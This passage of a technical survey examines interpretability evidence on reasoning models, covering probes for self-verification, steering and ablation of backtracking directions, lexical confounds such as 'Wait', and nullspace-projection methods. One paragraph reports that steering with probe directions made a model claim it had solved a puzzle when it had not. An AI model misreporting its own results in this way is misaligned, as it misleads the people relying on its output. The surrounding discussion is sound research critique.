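| Maze, four to six moves | 0.581 | 0.500 |

The candidate-only probe is at chance only in the maze. On the logic task, it reaches much of the full probe's score without the premises, so the score of 0.964 overstates how much the full probe depends on logical validity. The role swaps are better evidence, because the false conclusion is a grammatical sentence made from nearly the same words as the true one. The mazes remove the claim's own cues completely, and they show a smaller effect on short paths and almost no effect on longer ones.

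Villuri and colleagues also let models write out their conclusions freely. In that setting, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, matched or outperformed the probes. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict labels, the features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. These models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are easy to spot, so the result doesn't show that Zhang and colleagues' probe also relies on surface features.

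### Outcome words inside a number puzzle

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that check its answers. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries one calculation after another, writing "(this works)" if the result matches the target and "(not 28)" if it doesn't.

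Linear probes predicted which mark would follow, usually with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers. According to the paper, the next token at the probed position is always the opening bracket, so the probe is not just reading the model's next-token prediction. It could still be detecting an advance prediction of "this" or "not" after the bracket, because that word is the label.

The model checks every attempt in these traces. The probe distinguishes checks that succeed from checks that fail, but its data includes no examples of the model not checking.

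#### From attention heads to the word "success"

Each layer of the model contains a gated linear unit (GLU), a block that adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

$$\text{GLU}(h) = \sum_j m_j(h)\,v_j$$

The weights $m_j$ depend on the current activation $h$, while the vectors $v_j$ stay the same. The logit lens shows which words each vector promotes. Lee and colleagues selected the 50 vectors in each layer most closely aligned with the probe's "solved" direction, and another 50 for "not solved". Some of the first group promote words such as "correctly" and "yes", and some of the second promote words such as "failed" and "impossible", often in Chinese.

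They then looked for attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In 33 of the model's 576 heads, at least 10% of the attention went to the target number when the model had reached the right result. They disabled different parts of the model on 300 puzzles it had solved.

| What Lee and colleagues disabled | Effect when the model reached the target |
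|---|---|
| The GLU vectors for "solved" | "This" became less likely but remained the top prediction |
| The 33 attention heads | The model almost always failed to recognise the solution |
| Three of those heads | The same |

In the first test, the probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to either 0.70 or 0.54, as the paper gives both figures. With the heads disabled, the model marked correct solutions as wrong and kept searching. Most of the "solved" vectors also became nearly inactive or took negative weights.

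This does not prove that the comparison happens in those heads, because they give the model access to the target number, which any later component would need to check the result. Other small sets of heads also worked, so the three are not a unique mechanism. Lee and colleagues claim only to have found critical components of a larger mechanism.

#### Can a component that promotes a word belong to the check?

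A model that checks a result has to turn the outcome into a word at some point, so the "solved" vectors can promote words for success, as the logit lens shows, without being a lexical confound. A vector that becomes active when the result matches the target, and then makes "this" more likely, is part of that process. The ablations support this reading for the GLU vectors, because their activity depends on heads that attend to the target. However, "this" was still the more likely output without the GLU vectors, so the verdict does not depend on them alone.

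A component that promotes a word can therefore also take part in a check. In Lee and colleagues' traces, the result of the check and the word nearly always coincide, so a probe may not show which one the component follows. One could separate them by training the model to write "A" for a solved puzzle and "B" for an unsolved one. If the same vectors still became active on solved puzzles, they would represent more than a plan to write "this".

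Villuri and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a change can matter. When they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. An AUC this close to 0 means that the model still separated valid from invalid conclusions but matched them to the wrong letters.

The Countdown mechanism may not generalize well to other models or tasks. In a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, disabling the corresponding attention heads mostly delayed the correct verdict. The model first marked a correct solution as wrong, then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Countdown prompts also include the target number, while in many other problems the model has nothing to compare its answer with.

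### Decoding correctness without improving it

A model could encode whether its reasoning is on track without that encoding being useful for controlling the model. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this with ChainSearch, a harder version of Countdown in which the model writes "BACK" when it returns to an earlier state. They trained a model of only 3 million parameters from scratch. This made a broad search practical and avoided a problem they see in Zhang and colleagues' work, where the models may have seen the public MATH problems in training and the probe may partly detect memorised answers.

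The two labels are reachability, which is whether the target can still be reached from the current numbers without going back, and final-answer correctness, which is whether the trace ends in a correct answer. Both differ from backtracking. In one training example with a target of 202, "BACK" appears after the trace reaches 200 with a 2 still unused, even though adding the 2 would solve the puzzle.

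Probes predicted final-answer correctness better than chance early in the trace, and their AUC reached about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues built steering directions from the probes' weights, from differences of means, and by optimising a vector to make a correct final answer more likely. They varied the layer, component, position and strength, and compared each steered run with an unsteered run on the same problem.

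None of the methods helped consistently. In one set of attention-head tests with 256 problems per condition, difference-of-means steering corrected five answers and spoiled four. The optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three, and the probe's direction, applied to all 22 heads, corrected three and spoiled seven. With so few changed answers, a gain of about two percentage points could go undetected in a single condition, but a large one would have shown up. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. Yuan and colleagues got a similar result when they subtracted their error direction, which changed accuracy by −6 to +4 points.

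Steering might fail because a direction averaged over many puzzles can represent "this is going well" but can't specify which numbers to multiply next. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, multiplying 10 by 50 is a good move because subtracting 75 then gives 425. On another puzzle, the right move uses other numbers. Failure to steer therefore does not show that the probe read only superficial wording or that the model never uses the signal.

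Lee and colleagues changed their model's output by adding the probe's directions, and the model could then write that it had found a solution when it had not. They changed the model's verdict on its solution, whereas Nwadike and colleagues tried to improve the solution itself. A vector that makes a model write "this works" can change the verdict without improving the solution. Similarly, directions for verbalised confidence can affect backtracking without making answers more accurate.

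### Which findings concern the act of checking

Training a probe for checking requires examples in which the model checks and examples in which it doesn't, but most of these datasets don't contain both.

| Study | What the label records | Bearing on checking as an act |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Whether a step tests an earlier result | Direct, but the label favours explicit wording |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether an intermediate answer is right | None; checked and unchecked answers share a label |
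| Yuan and colleagues | Whether the trace ends in a wrong answer | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Whether an attempt is marked as solved | The ablations concern how a check works; the probe reads its verdict |
| Villuri and colleagues | Whether a given claim is true | Indirect; every question asks for a check |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Whether the target is reachable or the final answer right | None |

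A probe for the act of verification would need a separate test. Readers could label passages in which a model substitutes an answer back into an equation or recomputes a sum, including passages with no phrase announcing the check. The comparison set would contain equations and sums that only move the solution forward. Both sets should have the same proportion of right answers, so that a probe that detects only correctness would score at chance. If a probe trained on checks that open with "let me double-check" also detected the unannounced checks, it would be responding to more than the phrase.

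## Steering and ablation experiments

A probe can show that an activation goes with a label, but not that the model uses what the probe reads. To find that out, researchers change the activation and see what the model writes next. Steering adds a direction $v$ at some strength $\alpha$. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the unit vector $\hat v$:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

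If adding a direction to a model's activations increases backtracking, or removing it reduces backtracking, the direction affects backtracking but doesn't necessarily represent it. After writing "Wait", a model has to continue with something that fits, and a revision often does. A direction that only makes "Wait" more likely could therefore also produce real revisions.

### A direction from before the cue

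Ward and colleagues tried to keep the cue word out of their direction by recording activations before the model reached it. A distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the backtracking sentences. The researchers averaged the activations at layer 10 of 32 from 13 to 8 tokens before each of these sentences, then subtracted the average over all sampled positions. This window usually covers the start of the previous sentence. Directions from it raised the share of cue words more than directions taken at the backtracking sentence.

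At least seven tokens separate the window from the backtracking sentence, so the activations can't be predicting "Wait" as the next word. Other lexical differences could remain. Hesitations may come in runs, and the window covers where an earlier "Hmm" or "Wait" would appear. Sentences before a revision may also share a typical opening, such as "So the answer". Dropping every window that contains a cue word would control for the runs, and a comparison set with the same openings would control for the shared openings.

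Ward and colleagues computed a second direction by running the same traces through Llama 3.1 8B, the distilled model's base model. The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which they interpret as a sign of a shared representation. But both models processed identical text, so the directions would also be similar if they captured only the wording of the window.

The steering results are more informative, because adding either direction made the distilled model write many more cue words but did not have this effect on the base model. The base model also has a row for "Wait" in its output matrix, so a vector that only raised the logit for that word directly should have worked there too. The distilled model must have learned a response to the direction that the base model lacks, which may be to reconsider its reasoning or only to write "Wait".

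### What the logit lens leaves out

To test whether the direction spells out a cue word, Ward and colleagues applied the logit lens and summarised the token scores in a single number:

$$s(v) = (W_U v) \cdot \frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert_1}$$

The vector $a$ has a 1 for each cue token and a 0 for every other token, and $\lVert a \rVert_1$ is the number of cue tokens, so the score is the average of $u_k \cdot v$ over the cue tokens, where $u_k$ is token $k$'s row of the matrix. The base model's layer-10 direction had no significant positive score. Directions from later layers scored higher but were worse at steering. Ward and colleagues conclude that the layer-10 direction captures a more abstract concept that causes backtracking.

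The choice of tokens may hide part of the effect. The list covers all tokens that contain "wait" or "but", in upper or lower case. Taken literally, that includes "button" and "attribute", whose scores would dilute those of "But".

A raw score also says little without the scores of competing tokens. Adding $v$ just before the output changes the log-probability of token $k$ by approximately

$$\Delta \log P(k) \approx u_k \cdot v - \sum_j P(j)\,(u_j \cdot v)$$

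so what matters is how the token scores relative to the others that the model considers likely. If cue tokens scored 0 and the other likely tokens scored −2, the lens would report nothing, yet the odds of a cue word against those tokens would rise about sevenfold.

The most serious gap is the 22 layers between layer 10 and the output. If the matrix $J$ approximates their response to a small change, steering changes the score of token $k$ by

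$$u_k \cdot (v + Jv)$$

and the logit lens measures only $u_k \cdot v$. A later layer could detect $v$ and write the direction for "Wait", and $s(v)$ would still be zero. The response of later layers can be large. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, edited one layer at a time in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, on five mathematics traces. For 43 of the 44 layers, the change had grown by the time it reached the last layer. A gradient of the kind that Troitskii and colleagues computed would include both terms.

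If a model usually opens its revisions with "Wait", any decision to revise must raise the probability of that word, so a large second term would not mean that the direction is lexical. The logit lens can rule out the simplest lexical explanation, but testing whether the direction represents more than the word requires checking whether steering changes anything else.

### Cue words as the measure of success

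Ward and colleagues measured the effect of steering as the share of words in a trace that are "wait" or "hmm". They compared sentences containing "wait" with GPT-4o's backtracking labels at four steering strengths.

| Steering strength | "Wait" sentences that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking | Labelled backtracking sentences that contain "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
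| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% |

Under strong steering, GPT-4o is less likely to label a "wait" sentence as backtracking. Suppose that steering at strength 12 raised the number of "wait" sentences from 100 to 400 (invented counts). At the rates in the table, the number labelled as backtracking would rise from 63 to 191, so only about 42% of the additional "wait" sentences would be labelled as backtracking.

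The researchers read the sentences found by the keyword and judged about 83% to be real backtracking, a higher share than GPT-4o's labels gave. They found that GPT-4o sometimes gave such sentences another label, such as estimating uncertainty. These errors could explain why the percentages are low, but they would explain the drop only if GPT-4o made more of them on steered text.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) treats its own phrase count more cautiously, calling it a surface measure and using it only to compare conditions, not to count real revisions. Its phrase list was complete before any intervention, so the researchers could not choose phrases to favour a result. But Ward and colleagues' figures suggest that even comparisons between conditions can mislead, because steering may change how often a phrase accompanies a real revision.

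Measures of whether a trace contains any cue phrase also depend on its length. In *The Value Axis*, 83% of the attempts with a backtracking phrase were still running after 2,000 tokens, compared with 45% of the others. Longer traces have more chances to include such a phrase, so steering that only made a model write more could raise these measures.

#### Noise and random directions

Ward and colleagues compared adding their direction with five other interventions: adding the mean activation, adding random noise, amplifying the activation, and adding directions for deduction or for setting up the problem. Their direction produced a much higher share of "Wait" than any of the others. The deduction and problem-setup directions are especially useful controls because they were computed with the same subtraction method from the same kind of text.

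Random noise also raised the share of "Wait". The paper calls the effect non-trivial and adds, from informal inspection, that the text stayed coherent and the model seemed more prone to backtrack. In a post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues call the effect slight compared with that of their direction. Noise may cause errors that the model then corrects, or "Wait" may be a likely word whenever something disturbs the model. Either way, a rise in "Wait" after steering does not by itself show that the direction is related to backtracking.

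The rise has to exceed what a random direction would cause. Adding fresh noise at every token is a weaker control, because the noise partly cancels out over a passage, whereas a steering vector pushes the same way each time. A stricter control would add one random vector of the same length as the steering vector at every token, repeat this with perhaps 20 different random vectors, and compare the range of their effects with the effect of the real direction. The steering strength also has to be chosen carefully, since strong steering can damage the output in general, as it probably did in Ma and colleagues' test.

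#### The same direction as a probe

The direction did poorly as a probe. Ward and colleagues projected activations onto it and found positive values at many tokens throughout a trace. The direction was absent in some places where the model backtracked and present in others where it did not. They suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, which would also explain why steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. In their post, they report that attempts to interpret it as "uncertainty" were inconclusive.

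Steering with this direction can make a model write "Wait", but probing with it can't reliably detect when the model backtracks. A steering result therefore doesn't validate a probe, even when both use the same vector.

### Confidence, cue words and stopping

Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction changed the probability of a cue word about as much as their stopping direction did, but the stopping direction had little effect on stated confidence. A confidence of 8 out of 9 has little room to rise, which could have hidden an effect, so they divided the proposals into ten groups by initial confidence. In every group, the stopping direction shifted stated confidence by less than one point on average.

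Reversing the steering along the direction for predicting cue words changed the probability of a cue word by 0.79 to 0.95, depending on the model, but changed stated confidence by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. The confidence direction also differs from the cue-word direction under the logit lens. In Olmo 3 32B, it decodes to words such as "questionable" at one end and "flawless" at the other, rather than to connectives or the closing tag.

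#### Fewer cue words, but not many more endings

Another experiment compares cue words with what the model does next. Cheng and colleagues took mid-trace answer proposals that were followed by a cue word, and either appended a sentence or steered the last token of the proposal with the confidence direction. They measured the probability of a cue word and whether the model ended its reasoning within 128 tokens. The table gives changes from the unsteered baseline in per cent.

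| Intervention | Olmo 3, cue word | Olmo 3, ending | Qwen 3, cue word | Qwen 3, ending | Distilled R1, cue word | Distilled R1, ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence appended | +6.3 | +6.2 | −3.4 | +18.2 | −10.8 | +23.8 |
| Confident sentence appended | −2.7 | +15.9 | −13.9 | +27.3 | −31.0 | +44.2 |
| Steering at full strength | −47.9 | +10.5 | −70.3 | +15.6 | −70.8 | +26.2 |

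Steering made cue words far less likely and reduced them the most in every model, but the confident sentence ended the reasoning most often. For Qwen 3, even the neutral sentence ended the reasoning slightly more often than steering did. After steering, the models must often have continued reasoning without opening the next sentence with a listed cue.

The steering here is strong, since a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the average activation at that point in the network, and it applies to one token only. *From Emergence to Control* also measured accuracy, not just use of the word, and found that steering improved it more than appending "wait" did.

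#### Effects over the rest of the trace

Cheng and colleagues then applied the direction throughout the model's continuation from a proposal. They chose strengths that left accuracy nearly unchanged. After mid-trace proposals, steering towards confidence shortened the remaining text by 1,323 tokens on average, and steering away from confidence lengthened it by 2,511. In a separate test, they steered at a strength of 0.1 from the start of the trace, before the positions of the proposals were known.

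| Model | Further proposals, towards confidence | Further proposals, away from confidence | Length, steered from the start | Accuracy, steered from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −6.21 | +6.01 | −15.2% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | −1.98 | +4.93 | −8.4% | −0.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | −4.36 | +3.31 | −20.0% | −1.2 points |

Accuracy fell mostly on harder problems. Olmo's score on the AIME 2026 competition dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, or six fewer correct attempts out of 120. Waiting for 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the average accuracy loss, but the reduction in length was only about half as large, and less than half as large for Qwen.

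These outcomes extend well beyond the next word, but they are still weak evidence about backtracking in the sense of revising an answer. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, and it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. After a proposal, the model therefore mostly returned to the same answer, which is closer to verification. Four fewer proposals could mean that the model skipped four confirmations.

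A shorter trace also does not show that a direction represents confidence. The stopping direction, which for Olmo promotes the closing tag, had a comparable effect on length. A vector that only suppressed "Wait" after each proposal might also shorten traces, since the model would more often close its reasoning. How often the final answer differs from the first proposal would be a better outcome to measure.

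Cheng and colleagues also had the models rewrite their proposals under steering. In one Olmo trace, the unsteered model proposed 107 and then raised the possibility of a smaller answer, while the steered model wrote that it would go with 107. The direction thus affects how confidently a model writes as well as when it stops. Cheng and colleagues point out that steering along a direction does not prove that the model normally relies on it to the same degree.

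### Uncertainty and attempts to purify the direction

Yan and colleagues steered with their keyword-based reflection direction to reduce token use. Subtracting it in QwQ-32B shortened the reasoning on grade-school mathematics by 32% and lowered accuracy by 0.14 points. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the same setting saved a similar share of tokens in a distilled 8-billion-parameter model but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The direction evidently controls some behavior that is redundant in the stronger model but useful in the weaker one.

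They also argue that the direction encodes uncertainty, because projections onto it at the end of the reasoning predict whether the answer is right. They gave a logistic classifier one projection for each attention and feed-forward block, and compared this classifier with one that uses the last layer's activation.

| Model | AUC, last layer | AUC, reflection projections | F1, reflection projections |
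|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 0.736 | 0.772 | 0.948 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 0.716 | 0.850 | 0.976 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.555 | 0.564 | 0.839 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and the high values mean little here. The Llama model answers 90.1% of these questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would give an F1 of 0.948, the same as the classifier's. The same strategy would give 0.975 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The AUCs support a modest link between the projections and correctness in the two distilled models and almost none in QwQ-32B. Projections onto random directions at the same layers would be a better baseline, because the projections come from every layer and the current baseline comes from only one.

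Hu and colleagues worry that such directions mix reflection with reasoning in general, and they try to purify theirs. After subtracting the mean activation of non-reflective positions from that of reflective ones, they keep only the part of the result that lies in the main directions of variation, which they find by principal component analysis (PCA). They then remove any overlap with $\mu$, the average activation of both groups scaled to length 1:

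$$d = \tilde d - (\mu \cdot \tilde d)\,\mu$$

Here $\tilde d$ is the direction after PCA. The second step removes what reflective and non-reflective text have in common, but a cue word is a difference between them. If the cue word's vector is perpendicular to $\mu$, the subtraction leaves it unchanged. PCA may well keep it too, because a word that appears in only some examples adds to the variation. Averaging over every token of a reflective step probably dilutes the cue more than either purification does.

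Hu and colleagues used a text-pattern search to label the data for two of their three models, so the original contrast probably contains the lexical cue. They claim only to remove one measured source of entanglement. Their method works well for its purpose, reducing reasoning tokens by an average of 16.9% across six model-benchmark pairs. Wording could still account for much of the direction, because that would not make the reduction any smaller.

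### Ablation and the claim that backtracking is decorative

*Backtracking is Decorative* (ICML 2026) reports that removing an internal signal that drives backtracking cut the rate of backtracking roughly in half without changing the model's accuracy. The result held in several model families, on mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. The abstract also reports that the model decides to backtrack before it writes the interrupting word.

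The abstract describes backtracking as a model interrupting itself with "Wait, ..." or "Actually, ..." to try a different approach, but it does not say how the researchers counted it, and the conclusion depends on the counting method. If they searched for cue words, the ablation may have removed the words while the model kept revising in other ways, and the result would show that the words are decorative. If they counted abandoned approaches or changed answers, the result would show that many of the revisions made no difference.

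Even in the second case, the remaining half could include all the hesitations that matter. Cheng and colleagues' traces repeat the same proposed answer so often that a model could lose a large share of its hesitations and still make every useful correction.

An intervention can also have a real effect even when measured accuracy doesn't change. Suppose that on 1,000 problems, backtracking turns 40 wrong answers into right ones and 15 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 2.5 points. An intervention that halved both numbers would lower accuracy by about 1.25 points. At 80% accuracy, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the loss would probably go unnoticed.

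*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* reports 34% higher accuracy on questions where the model reversed its leading answer than on the others, and concludes that revising makes the model more accurate. This is only a correlation, since the two groups contain different questions. Preventing reversals on the same questions would be a better test. Still, the comparison counts changed answers rather than words, so it is a useful contrast to a claim about "Wait".

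#### Why removing one direction settles little

Ablation seems to offer a simple test of whether a model needs the information that a probe reads. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that removing a single direction usually leaves that information in place. Suppose an activation contains the same bit $y$ twice:

$$h = (y, y)$$

Setting the first number to zero breaks a probe that uses it, but a new probe trained on the ablated activation $(0, y)$ recovers $y$ perfectly from the second number. The model's accuracy collapses if the rest of the model uses the first number and doesn't change if it uses the second. The activation still contains the information in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model depends on it.

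Jiang found the same pattern in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones. Probes refitted after ablation recovered essentially all of their accuracy (in one case, 0.988 compared with 0.987 before). When the task was counting open brackets, removing the probe's direction reduced one model's accuracy by nearly a third, although a refitted probe was still perfectly accurate.

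A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or the researcher reaches a limit. On the two formal tasks where removing one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. The models therefore relied in part on information that had looked unnecessary when only one direction was removed.

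Jiang's random controls also reveal the opposite problem, that a large drop in accuracy can be misleading. Deleting 100 random directions from the 128-dimensional models removed 31% to 64% of their above-chance accuracy on the bracket task, so a large drop there is weak evidence about brackets. A probe's direction may also carry so little of an activation's variation that removing it barely changes anything. Jiang therefore ignores single-direction results unless the direction carries at least three times as much variation as a random one.

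These models are much smaller than reasoning models, and the tasks have an exact correct state at every token. In the larger pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned, only 4 of 16 erasures reached chance before the limit. The method also leaves in place any information that only a nonlinear probe could read. But the logical point holds at any model size, and refitting a probe after an ablation takes very little compute.

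Other work on reasoning models also suggests that one direction is not enough. According to *Backtracking is Decorative*, the component that triggers a change of course is spread over many dimensions, and steering with a few directions does not reproduce it. The LessWrong post *The termination circuit* studied how a model decides to stop reasoning. Copying the full activation from the real stopping point to an earlier sentence boundary transferred the decision in about 99% of cases, while the best single direction recovered only about 20% of that effect. The modest rise in endings under Cheng and colleagues' steering is consistent with these results.

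A model may also compensate for what an ablation removes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies components that stay dormant until another is ablated and then take over its function. An ablation could therefore leave backtracking unchanged even if the model normally uses the ablated component for it.

If backtracking sentences mostly open with "Wait", erasing every direction that predicts the backtracking label also removes the model's prediction of "Wait". The model would then write "Wait" less often whether or not it could still revise. It is better to first erase the directions that predict cue words, using sentences that don't backtrack, and confirm that a refitted probe can no longer predict those words. The researcher can then check whether a backtracking probe still works and whether the model still corrects its mistakes.

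### Outcomes that would separate revision from wording

The word itself can cause a revision, so a researcher has to block that route to see what else a direction does. One way is to set the probability of every listed cue word to zero while steering. Let $R$ be the rate at which the model corrects an error. The effect that does not pass through the banned words is

$$R(\text{steered, banned}) - R(\text{unsteered, banned})$$

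Kou and colleagues plant one arithmetic error in the opening steps, so the final answer shows whether the model corrected it. The table gives invented results for 200 such problems per cell.

| Intervention | Corrected, cue words allowed | Corrected, cue words banned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| Random direction of the same length | 66 | 43 |
| Direction that acts only through the cue word | 110 | 42 |
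| Direction that promotes revision | 110 | 85 |

With cue words allowed, the last two directions look identical, even though the test measures corrected answers rather than word counts. With cue words banned, they differ by 43 problems, several times the standard error of about 9. The researcher should also run the test on openings without an error, because a direction that simply made the model more likely to change course would lead it to abandon correct work too.

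A short list of banned words will miss some cues. A steered model could write "Hold on" or switch to Chinese, since some of Cheng and colleagues' directions also decode to Chinese cue words. It is worth checking the corrected traces for such substitutes. The ban may also make the text less natural, so the comparison is with an unsteered model under the same ban.

In the opposite experiment, the researcher inserts "Wait" into the trace where the model would have written it, ablates the direction from that point on, and counts corrections. If the model corrects as many errors as it does without the ablation, and a refitted probe can't recover the information, the model doesn't need the direction to correct errors once the word is in the trace.

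A researcher could also add the direction only in the sentence before the cue, and stop steering before the cue appears. If the model then revises more often after "Wait" than it does without steering, the direction has influenced what kind of passage follows. For problems with a few possible answers, the researcher could identify revisions with the three-step rule for reversals, which would also count revisions in traces that end with a wrong answer.
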